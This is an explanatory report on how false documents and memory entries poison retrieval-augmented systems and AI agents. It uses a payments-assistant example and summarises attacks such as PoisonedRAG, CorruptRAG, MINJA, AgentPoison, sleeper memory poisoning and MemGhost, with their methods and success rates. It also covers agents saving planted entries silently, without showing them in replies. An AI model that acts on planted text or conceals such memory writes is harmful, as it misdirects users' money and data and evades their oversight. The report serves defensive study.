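# Knowledge and memory poisoning in AI-assisted decision systems: provenance, confidence and correction

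## How AI systems store information and act on it later

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training sets its parameters, the billions of numbers it uses to compute those predictions, and they normally stay fixed once people start using the model. So a model on its own has no access to a contract signed last week or to what a customer said in an earlier conversation. Developers usually store such information as text outside the model and add the relevant parts to the model's input when a request comes in.

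Some of this text sits in a retrieval store, a collection of documents that an AI system searches, adding the best matches to the model's input before it answers. The rest sits in agent memory, which consists of notes that an AI agent (a model that can also take actions, such as sending email or moving money) writes during one session and reads in later ones. Each stored passage or note is called an entry. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), retrieval systems originally drew on documents that someone maintained from outside, while agent memory grew out of the agent's own work. The distinction has since become less clear because the two use mostly the same technology.

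Poisoning means deliberately placing false or harmful content in a store so that it affects later answers or actions. A lot of bad content also gets in by accident because nobody checked it. Unreviewed information is the broader term for anything stored without a check.

### Searching a retrieval store

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the technique its name, usually shortened to RAG. The design it describes is still the reference point, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) compares 128 widely cited studies against it.

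Much of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Lewis and colleagues took a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and cut each article into separate 100-word passages, 21 million in all. An encoder, a model trained for this one job, then turned each passage into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Training pushes the encoder to produce vectors that point in similar directions for a question and a passage that answers it.

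When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector of the same length and compares it with the stored ones. For a question vector q and a passage vector d, the score is the inner product:

q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Many systems first scale every vector to length 1. This sum then equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For example, with vectors of two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a passage at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.6 against a passage at (0, 1). In top-k retrieval, the system places the k highest-scoring passages in the model's input along with the question. Lewis and colleagues trained with k at 5 or 10. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a small set-up, with passages of 80 to 140 tokens (words or fragments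 of words), vectors of 384 numbers and a k between 2 and 5.

This procedure doesn't test whether a passage is true. The score only roughly measures closeness of meaning. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) warns that general-purpose encoders can miss subtle distinctions in specialist text. Two sentences that differ only in a bank account number will probably get almost the same vector. Because k is small, the system uses only a few passages from the whole collection, and a false passage needs only to score high enough to be one of them.

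Lewis and colleagues tested how closely a model's answers follow the store, using 82 political offices whose holders changed between 2016 and 2018. They built one index from a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a 2018 copy, and asked the same model who held each office. With the matching index, the model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. It named only 12% of the 2016 leaders with the 2018 index, and 4% of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 index.

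They presented this as an advantage because an operator can update the system by swapping the index, without retraining the model. It also means that a wrong index can produce wrong answers. I would not apply the percentages to current systems, because the model that wrote the answers had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and a larger model has more knowledge of its own to set against a bad passage. On one set of questions, even this small model was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

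### The memory cycle

An agent's memory changes as the agent works, which requires decisions that may not arise with a fixed document collection. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists these as what to store, when to update it, how to settle conflicts and what to delete. The example from here on is a payments assistant, an agent that reads a company's mail, keeps notes on suppliers and pays their invoices.

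The cycle starts when an assistant saves information, such as when a user asks it to note that a supplier's bank account is A. Many agents also decide for themselves what to save, under a standing instruction to keep whatever seems useful from the content they read, including web pages, documents and emails from strangers.

As notes accumulate, the system consolidates them by merging, shortening or rewriting entries. *MEMOIR* (2026) describes a cautious version that replaces overlapping notes with a merged one only if the merged note passes two threshold tests and is short enough relative to the originals. A separate operation retires outdated facts, which the system can later restore. Consolidation can remove the uncertainty attached to a claim or the record of who made it.

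Later the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice, and retrieval works much as in a document store, often with an extra term. In the system from *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), the score of a memory m for a query q is

score(m, q) = rel(m, q) + imp(m)

where rel is cosine similarity and imp is importance. For the record of a single task, importance is the score the agent earned on that task; for a reusable procedure, it is the procedure's success rate. The top k entries go into the agent's input. Past success is a sensible thing to reward, but it depends on somebody noticing failures. A transfer to the wrong account may well register as a completed payment.

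To act, the agent places the retrieved notes in the model's input beside the request, and the model picks an action. The system then draws on the result when it writes new notes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what influenced an action and what supports it. For example, a false note can cause a payment without giving a good reason for it, so a log that links the payment to the note explains the payment but doesn't justify it.

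### Why a stored falsehood outlasts its session

In a system without memory, a false message can affect only the answer to the request that contains it, because the next request starts from a clean input. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, points out that memory removes this limit, because a false statement accepted once comes back in every later session that matches it. Memory also makes the attacker's job easier. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, note that other attacks on a model's input need the harmful text to be present every time, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write.

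The delay also hides the attack. In March, the assistant saves a line from an email, and no money moves. In April, the user makes an ordinary request and the assistant consults its notes. Neither session looks odd. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a detector which examines one exchange at a time cannot observe both the start and the end of such an attack. The claim has also gained credibility by April, because the model now receives it as something the agent already knows rather than as a stranger's email. Dash and colleagues found that current systems retrieve entries without verifying their origin.

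### Poisoned training data and prompt injection

People also use the word "poisoning" for attacks on training data, which work differently. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on AI systems by what the attacker controls. Poisoning training data requires control over some of the text the model learns from. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

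Poisoning training data changes the model's parameters, where there is no false sentence to find and delete. An attack on a store that the model reads from leaves the model unchanged and puts the false text where people can read and edit it. This makes repair easier in principle, but the attacker also needs less access and may only have to send an email.

In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its operator had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text with an instruction to approve the application, and the model follows it. This is indirect prompt injection because the candidate supplies only a document and has no access to the system.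 The attack works because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. They receive both as text and predict what follows.

An attacker can use prompt injection to poison a store, for instance with an email that orders the assistant to save a new account number. But text that contains no instructions can also poison it. In one of Karunanidhi's tests, the user has 20 playlists on a music service, and the false entry is a short exchange that is ordinary except that the assistant puts the number at 15. A filter that looks for commands would miss this entry, as it would miss an email that politely announces new bank details.

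### Three causes of a false entry

Attackers are only one source of false entries, but an attacker who can guess what users will ask can word an entry to match those questions, which makes the system more likely to retrieve it.

Stored information can also become wrong through honest error, without any attacker, as when a clerk mistypes a digit or software corrupts good information by itself. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested agents that repeatedly condensed their past work into written lessons, in four existing test environments and one built for the purpose. Performance rose briefly or levelled off, then declined, and some agents ended up worse than the same agents with no memory. One reason was that they grouped together experiences that had little in common and drew a lesson from the mixture. The tests used simulated tasks and a particular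 style of consolidation, so they show that the decline can happen but are weaker evidence of how often it does in deployed products.

The remaining cause is that the world changes. Some entries, like the 2016 index of world leaders, were true when written and later became false.

When an agent retrieves a wrong entry, it may not be able to tell which of the three causes produced it, because all three leave behind the same kind of sentence. A remedy for one cause can also make another worse. Preferring the newest entry deals well with outdated facts but helps an attacker, whose message will often be the newest. Refusing to change established entries makes it harder for an attacker to replace them but keeps outdated facts in place.

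### When the supplier's account changes

The payments assistant in the earlier example has account A on record for a supplier because its user said to use that account. An email then arrives in the supplier's name, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that future payments should go to account B. Some weeks later, an invoice falls due.

If the email is fraudulent, A is still correct and a payment to B goes to a thief. If the supplier really has changed accounts, B is correct, A is out of date, and a payment to A bounces or goes astray. A genuine supplier could also mistype B, in which case neither number works. The email's wording can be identical in all three cases, so even a careful reading can't show which one is true.

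Always obeying such emails and always ignoring them are both poor rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that the invoice is for £40,000, money sent to a thief is gone, and a payment to a closed account costs £200 in fees and delay. If one such email in fifty is fraudulent, obeying loses an average of £800 per email and ignoring loses £196. If one in a thousand is fraudulent, obeying loses £40 and ignoring about £200, so the better rule depends on the fraud rate. A £10 phone call to a number the company already had on file beats both rules at either rate, provided the call gives a reliable answer. Knowing when to call is harder, and the assistant can raise the question only if its notes still show that account B came from an email and account A from the user.

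### Where a defender can act

Karunanidhi works with two points of defence, when content enters memory and when the agent retrieves it. Lin and colleagues divide the life of an entry into six phases, including the sharing of entries between agents and the rollback of bad ones. For someone who builds or runs a system, it is convenient to sort the choices by the job to be done. In the payments case they look like this:

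- Storing: the operator decides whether a claim from an email may enter memory at all, and whether it may overwrite what the user said or must sit beside it.
- Labelling: each entry can carry its provenance, meaning the record of where it came from and how it was derived, along with a mark of how certain the claim is.
- Retrieving: the system can bring up A and B together, or give less room to entries from outside the company. It could also leave B out until someone confirms it, at the price of missing a genuine change.
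- Acting: a gate, which is a check outside the model that can block an action or require a person's approval, can hold any payment to an account the company has never paid before.
- Auditing: a reviewer can look through the store for unconfirmed changes before an invoice falls due, or trace a bad payment back to the entry behind it.
- Repairing: once someone establishes that B was false, the operator has to withdraw it, find the summaries and later notes that absorbed it, and keep the supplier's legitimate entries intact.

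## How false documents in a searchable collection change answers

A false document can change an answer only if the search retrieves it for that question and the model then relies on it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) built an attack around these two requirements. Researchers usually compare new attacks on retrieval stores with this one.

### Two conditions for a false text

The attacker first picks a question and the answer they want the system to give. In one example from Zou and colleagues, the question is who runs OpenAI and the chosen answer is Tim Cook. The attacker can add texts to the collection but can't read what is already in it or query the model that writes the answers.

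Suppose there are M target questions, Q₁ to Q_M, with chosen answers R₁ to R_M, and the attacker may add N texts for each question. D is the clean collection and G is the set of added texts. The attacker wants the G that maximises

(1/M) · Σᵢ I[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ ]

E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G) stands for the k passages that the retriever picks for question Qᵢ from the enlarged collection. I[…] is 1 if the model then gives the attacker's chosen answer and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result.

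An attacker who can see neither the collection nor the model can't directly work out which texts will produce the chosen answer, so Zou and colleagues set two conditions for each text instead. The retrieval condition requires the text to be among the k passages the retriever picks. The generation condition requires the model to give the chosen answer when given that text alone.

Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. A bare copy of the question would almost always come up in the search, but it gives the model no information. The attack therefore joins two pieces of text. One is a passage of about 30 words, written by another language model, that supports the false answer. The attacker checks that a model reading the passage gives the false answer and asks for a new draft if it doesn't. Getting a passage that worked took fewer than three tries on average.

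The other piece of text is meant to get the passage retrieved, and how the attacker writes it depends on what they know about the encoder. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows nothing about the encoder and puts the question in front of the passage, since no text is closer to a question than the question itself. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the encoder's parameters and adjusts the wording to raise the similarity score. Anyone can get these parameters if the operator uses a publicly available encoder. Having them made little difference in most of the tests.

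Zou and colleagues also tested the question and the false passage separately, using five texts per question. Texts containing only the question filled all five retrieved places but produced the chosen answer only 3% of the time. Texts containing only the false passage filled about half the places and produced the chosen answer 69% of the time. Texts containing both filled 96% of the places and produced the chosen answer 97% of the time.

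### Five texts among millions

Those figures come from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Zou and colleagues also used HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles (5.2 million passages), and MS-MARCO, which pairs Bing queries with web documents (8.8 million). They took 100 questions with short factual answers from each dataset, added five false texts per question, and set k to 5. With PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across all eight models tested, success rates ranged from 88% to 99%.

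The scoring probably overstates the attack's success slightly, because it counts any response that contains the false answer, even if the model mentions that answer only to reject it. When Zou and colleagues read the responses themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

Five false passages were enough in a collection of 2.7 million, about 0.0002% of the total, because the model receives only the five retrieved passages, and nearly all of those were false for a target question. Zou and colleagues repeated the test on a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages, and the success rate on the Natural Questions items fell only from 97% to 95%. Adding passages doesn't help unless some of them score higher than the false ones for that question.

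When a system retrieves five passages (k = 5), one false passage is 20% of what the model receives and three are a majority. An operator can dilute false passages by retrieving more passages overall. If an attacker has planted five and the system retrieves 50, at most 10% of the retrieved passages are false. On HotpotQA, this cut the attack's success rate, but only to 41%. The share of false passages among those retrieved matters far more than their share of the collection, but it doesn't determine the answer alone. Most of the additional passages may be on the right topic without containing the right answer, in which case they don't contradict the false ones.

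The attack is also hard to notice if an operator tracks only overall accuracy. When Zou and colleagues tested the poisoned Natural Questions collection with 1,000 other questions, the system retrieved the black-box texts for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

### One text instead of five

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that planting five texts per question takes a lot of work and is easy to notice. They tested 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in a system with no planted texts. For most questions, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the right answer, so five planted texts easily outnumber them.

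Their own attack, CorruptRAG, uses one text per question. The text repeats the question, describes the correct answer as outdated and presents the false answer as the latest information. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text to read more fluently.

With four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the two versions of CorruptRAG succeeded on 85% to 97% of Natural Questions items, compared with 52% to 75% for PoisonedRAG when it was also limited to one text. CorruptRAG did about as well on HotpotQA (84% to 98%), where questions combine several facts, presumably because the planted text states the final answer and the model doesn't have to work through the steps.

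The attack worked less often against an agent that breaks a question into a series of searches. When Zou and colleagues tested one, five planted texts succeeded on 52% to 72% of questions. The agent writes its own search queries, which probably match the question included in the planted texts less closely.

CorruptRAG's text has the same form as the bank-details email in the payments example and is just as hard to tell from an honest correction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a language model as a detector. It caught 95% of planted texts that contained an explicit command but only 10% of CorruptRAG's, and it wrongly flagged a fifth of the clean texts.

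### When the collection has more correct passages

A result about clean documents may be the most useful one for someone who runs a collection. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and seven defences, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. In the original Natural Questions collection, a typical question retrieved only one passage with the correct answer. They then built medium and large expansions of the collection by adding more passages with the correct answer.

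PoisonedRAG's success rate in the black-box setting fell from 62% on the original collection to 11% on the medium expansion and 3% on the large one. The fluent version of CorruptRAG succeeded more often, at 88%, 50% and 20% on the same three collections. The retrieval scores imply several planted texts per question even for CorruptRAG, so these aren't single-text results. The correct passages displaced false ones from the top five and contradicted those that remained.

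This works for facts that many people write about. It helps much less with a supplier's bank account number, which may appear in one contract and a few invoices. Company collections hold many such facts, and they are often the ones worth money to an attacker.

Some defences worked much better than others. On the original Natural Questions collection, PoisonedRAG's success rate was 62% when the user's question was reworded before the search. Filtering out passages with high perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text, lowered it only to 60%, which is unsurprising because a language model wrote most of each planted text. RobustRAG, a form of voting across passages, cut the rate to 31%. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the system answers, cut it to 5%.

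### Reranking and the attack that got past it

Many production systems rerank search results before generating an answer. The retriever fetches perhaps 100 passages, and a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and each passage together, picks the best few. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked whether reranking also protects against poisoning.

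They trained two small rerankers only on clean questions and passages. Before reranking, they attached the user's question to every candidate passage, so that a planted text gained nothing by repeating it. The table gives attack success rates on 500 questions from Natural Questions, with five planted texts per question. The answering model is Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the reranker is MiniLM.

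| Attack | No reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Open command to the model | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG, template version | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, fluent version | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| New attack, writing stage only | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| New attack, both stages | 82.2% | 72.2% |

With a reranker, the earlier attacks were much less effective and the system's normal accuracy rose by four points, so adding one looks worthwhile even for an operator who isn't thinking about attackers.

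Yang and colleagues designed an attack for this set-up. A language model writes a focused, confident paragraph in the style of an encyclopedia, which rerankers tend to rank highly. The attack then changes a few characters, about five per text on Natural Questions, where doing so most improves the reranker's score. This second step requires access to the parameters of the reranker or a similar one. Texts tuned on one of the two rerankers were less effective against the other but still worked. With one planted text, the full attack succeeded on 58.6% of Natural Questions items and 31.6% of MS-MARCO items.

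TrustRAG did much worse here than in the benchmark. The new attack still succeeded 48% of the time, and the time to answer 100 questions rose from 3.4 minutes to almost 17. A defence that does well against earlier attacks may not do well against an attacker who has studied the system.

All of these percentages come from models that are old or small by late-2026 standards. Zou and colleagues used PaLM 2, GPT-4 and open models from the same period, and the later studies mostly used GPT-4o-mini or open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Zhang, Xin and colleagues did compare ten models that were state of the art in early 2025. All of them were vulnerable, though Anthropic's Claude was much less so than the others. Current models may well do better on public facts that were in their training data. A better model seems less likely to help with a private fact if the only passage about it is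 false.

### Bixonimania, a disease that doesn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tried something similar on the open web. Her team invented bixonimania, a condition of sore eyes and discoloured eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. The team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer-reviewed), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's Nature report of 7 April 2026. The posts began in March 2024, and the preprints followed on 26 April and 6 May.

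Anyone who read the preprints would have seen that they were a joke. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers states that it is made up. *Bixonimania* (2024), the later of the two, has a more sober abstract that describes a trial with 50 participants, but it gives the wavelength of "blue" light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red.

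Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. Smithsonian magazine reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about eyelid colour and blue light. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other causes before bixonimania.

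The claim then entered the medical literature. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on nurse.org, reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the preprints as legitimate sources in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the mention in a peer-reviewed article made the disease look more real to the chatbots. The Cureus article had no evidence for the disease beyond the preprints. The journal retracted it on 30 March 2026. The preprint server has since taken down both preprints. According to its notice, it withdrew *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) for fabricated content on 10 April 2026, after the paper had been public for almost two years.

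It's unclear whether the claim reached the chatbots through training data or live web search, and only live search would count as poisoning of a searchable collection. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she was targeting Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers train on, but she also mentioned that chatbots take in live information from the internet. Live search seems the more likely route for Copilot's answer, which came within weeks of the first blog post, because developers usually need longer than that to collect data and to train and release a model. Later answers could have come by either route.

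The case doesn't give a success rate either, since neither magazine says how many conversations the team ran or how many ended in bixonimania. The target was also unusually easy because the team had made up the word, so a search for it could find little except their own texts, and nobody had yet written a page explaining that the disease was fake. A search today would mostly find articles about the hoax, which are similar to the correct passages added in the benchmark.

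### What to list for each collection

Success rates like these assume that the false text is already in the collection. Whether an attacker can put it there depends on the particular system, and the operator can investigate that without running any experiments. For each collection that the system searches, the operator should write down who can add a document, who can edit one, and who can influence what a document says without having any access. For the company in the payments example, the list might start like this:

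| Collection | Who can add | Who can edit | Who can influence from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contracts | Finance staff | Finance staff, IT administrators | Suppliers, who draft some of the text |
| Shared mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | Mailbox administrators | Anyone whose message a colleague forwards |
| Staff wiki | All employees | All employees | Authors of whatever employees paste in |
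| Public web pages | Any site owner | The same owner, at any time | Anyone who can post on the site |

The list should also include software. An import script that copies attachments into the contracts folder lets any supplier add a document, regardless of the folder's permissions.

Edits should have their own column because a document can change after someone has approved it. Zou and colleagues cite what they call a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. They also say that insiders could attack a company's private collection.

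Outside influence is probably the easiest to overlook. Cureus controlled what it published, and Osmanovic Thunström's team submitted nothing to it, but their invention still appeared there because other people cited it. Restricting a collection to peer-reviewed articles would not have kept the invention out.

For the few questions where a wrong answer would be expensive, it also helps to note how many passages in the collection answer each one and who wrote them. If the only passage giving a supplier's account number is in a document the supplier sent, anyone who can impersonate the supplier can change the answer.

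## How false entries get into an AI agent's memory and stay there

Because an AI agent writes its own memory notes, an operator needs to know which events make it save something and which outsiders can cause those events. A list of who can add files is useful for a document collection but shows very little about an agent's memory. Dash and colleagues call each kind of event that triggers a save a write channel, and they describe four.

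### Four occasions for saving a note

- **Direct instruction:** Some text tells the agent to save something, and the agent saves it as worded. The text should come from the user, but an email or a web page can contain the same kind of sentence.
- **Standing instruction:** The model applies the developer's rule to save whatever seems useful, so the payments assistant might keep an email about new bank details without anyone asking it to.
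- **Compaction:** When a session ends or grows too long for the model's input, the agent summarises it and saves the summary. A long email thread that keeps mentioning account B will probably leave account B in the summary.
- **Learned procedure:** After finishing a task, the agent writes down the steps so that it can repeat them. If one step was to take the account number from the supplier's latest email, the agent will do that next time too.

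Whoever writes a direct instruction also controls the wording of the entry. In all other cases the model generates the wording, so the attacker has to influence what it generates.

Dash and colleagues also list nine weaknesses that let outsiders use these channels. An operator can turn each one into a question about a particular system:

| Weakness | Channels affected | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
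| The model confuses instructions with data | Direct instruction | Can a sentence in an email make the agent save something? |
| The model loses track of which source a statement came from | Standing instruction, compaction | Does a note taken from an email mention the email? |
| The rule for saving is vague | Standing instruction | Does the rule list what the agent may save, or only ask for "important" information? |
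| The summarising prompt doesn't separate sources | Compaction | Can a supplier's claim end up beside the user's own words? |
| Nothing checks an entry before storage | Direct instruction, standing instruction, compaction | Does any software outside the model inspect new entries? |
| All sources share one input | Direct instruction, standing instruction, compaction | Is a stranger's text in the input when the agent decides what to save? |
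| Outsiders can set off compaction | Compaction | Would one very long document be enough? |
| Nothing checks a new procedure | Learned procedure | Does anyone read a procedure before the agent reuses it? |
| The agent refines procedures by repeating them | Learned procedure | Does a run without errors count as proof that every step was right? |

The last weakness is serious for payments, because the agent could count a transfer to the wrong account as a success and base later versions of the procedure on it.

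### Six attacks and two assistants

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 test cases. In each case, an agent does an ordinary task that involves the attacker's content, and a second model checks whether a false entry is now in the agent's memory. The user then makes a related request in a new session, and the second model checks whether the false entry affected the response.

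The cases were run on two personal assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes. In the table, "saved" is the share of attempts that put the false entry into memory, and "used" is the share of saved entries that affected the later session.

| Attack | Example | OpenClaw (saved, used) | Hermes (saved, used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | A web page tells the agent to remember that the user skips two-factor login | 18%, 44% | 43%, 86% |
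| Conditional command | A document tells the agent to save a security exemption once the user says yes | 68%, 14% | 76%, 93% |
| Repetition before compaction | A document claims in several wordings that returning users don't need two-factor login | 45%, 11% | 85%, 70% |
| Plausible fact | A network guide names the attacker's site as the usual place to re-enter a password | 8%, 6% | 65%, 42% |
| False precedent | A file describes a past job that succeeded using settings from the attacker's site | 32%, 12% | 73%, 35% |
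| Poisoned procedure | The agent turns a similar record into steps that it follows on every such job | not applicable | 58%, 62% |

Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of attempts that changed a later session. Averaged over the attacks, this share is about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

Hermes has a looser rule for saving, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also adds its saved memory to the model's input at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent searches for it. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve more readily are easier to exploit. Switching off this behavior would also make agents less useful on long projects.

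The two assistants differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much each design choice matters. Both ran on a single model, GPT-OSS-120B. For email, web browsing and the messaging service Slack, the researchers placed the attacker's content, labeled as external, beside the user's request instead of having the agent fetch it.

### From access to the store to an ordinary account

Earlier attacks needed much more access. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker could insert a few entries directly and knew the encoder's parameters.

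The attack depends on a trigger, a short phrase chosen so that the encoder gives requests containing it vectors that are close together and far from those of ordinary requests. The planted entries also contain the phrase, so they are the best match for any request that includes it, and the system rarely retrieves them otherwise.

Researchers tested the attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a medical-records agent, with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned. The agents retrieved planted entries 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. The abstract's figure of over 80% appears to be the retrieval rate. The attack reduced normal performance by less than 1%. It works only if someone gets the trigger into the user's request.

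MINJA, the attack described in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), requires only an ordinary account on an agent that keeps one memory for all its users and treats past exchanges as examples to follow. The attacker needs neither direct access to the memory nor a trigger.

Suppose the agent looks up medical records. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a false remark that A's data is now under patient B. The agent repeats the remark in its reasoning and looks up B, and the system stores the exchange. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the remark each time, and the agent keeps switching to B because it retrieves the earlier exchanges as examples. Eventually the memory contains normal-looking questions about A with reasoning that leads to B. The next person who asks about A's prescriptions may be given B's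 prescriptions instead.

On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a poisoned record, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim gave wrong results. One of the agents, a shopping assistant, was designed to store only exchanges that its user judged successful. This didn't stop the attack, presumably because the attacker was the user judging the exchanges.

The memories in these tests were nearly empty, starting with at most four records, and other users added only 30 to 50 questions. On one set of medical records, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% as the number of ordinary questions rose from 25 to 100, though it stayed above 80% on another medical set and on the shopping task. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that deployed systems accumulate far more legitimate records than these tests used. *MemPoison* (2026)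 adds that AgentPoison and MINJA both work less well when the memory system selects and rewrites what it stores, because rewriting can break up a trigger phrase or a chain of reasoning.

Separate memories for each user would block MINJA unless the attacker takes over someone's account. They don't help when the attacker's text is in something the user asks the agent to read.

### Documents that wait for the right question

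*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has no account and never talks to the assistant. The attacker puts text in a document or web page that the user asks the assistant about. The text is meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, for example that the user wants all exported files sent to a particular address. The paper calls this sleeper memory poisoning because the entry may have no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant.

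The attack has to get through three stages:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if retrieved)

Pulipaka and colleagues tested how often models save false memories, using 700 pairs of documents and false memories and the same attack template for each. When the models managed their own memory, they saved between 64% and almost 100% of the false preferences and beliefs, depending on the model. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, the range was 6.5% to 97%.

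The later stages depended heavily on what the user asked next. The system retrieved the false memory 90% to 98% of the time when the request was related to it, and 3% to 18% of the time when the request was unrelated. An operator who tests a suspect memory with random questions would probably miss most of the false entries in it.

When a false memory was retrieved for a related request, it influenced 42% to 85% of conversations and 60% to 89% of agent tasks. (ICML's listed abstract for *Hidden in Memory* gives the second range as a share of successful injections, but the results tables count only retrieved entries.) For false preferences in GPT-5.5, the three factors were 99.8%, 92% and 54%, so about half of all attempts would succeed. Across the six models, overall success on related requests was 41% to 74% for preferences and beliefs, and 3% to 66% for agent actions.

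Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three consumer chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude each saved 24 of the false memories, and Kimi saved 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their own tests, so these figures show that the method works on real products but don't estimate how often it would succeed.

### A single email

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, studied an attacker who sends one email and gets no feedback. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the false entry, gave no sign of it in its visible reply, and behaved differently in a later session.

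The MemGhost attack uses a small language model trained to write emails that plant false entries in an AI agent's memory. The model was trained against an imitation agent, so the attacker needs no contact with the real one beforehand. Training rewarded entries in files that agents load in every session more than entries in notes they would have to search for.

The experiment ran on a real mail server with 56 cases not used in training. In background mode the agent checks the inbox on a schedule, and in foreground mode the user asks it to check.

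| Agent | Model | Background | Foreground |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| NanoClaw | GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 78.6% |
| Hermes | GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% |
| Agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

Simple emails that asked the agent to silently save something never worked on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. An operator who tested only with these emails would conclude that the system is safe.

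OpenClaw was safer than Hermes in MPBench, but not here. The models and emails were different, but part of the reason may be where the false entries were stored. OpenClaw's infrequent memory searches don't protect it from a false entry in a file it always loads. It is therefore worth recording which memory stores an agent loads every time and which it loads only on request.

Success rates on three cheaper models were 75% to 91% in background mode and 21% to 77% in foreground mode. The lowest rate, 21%, was for MiniMax-M2.5, which saved the false entry in 98% of foreground cases but tended to reveal its reasoning in the reply, where a user could see it.

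Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then had the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. The attack's success rate on OpenClaw fell from 75% to 1.8%, but the agent still saved the false entry 68% of the time. The question makes the attack visible, but someone still has to read the reply and delete the entry.

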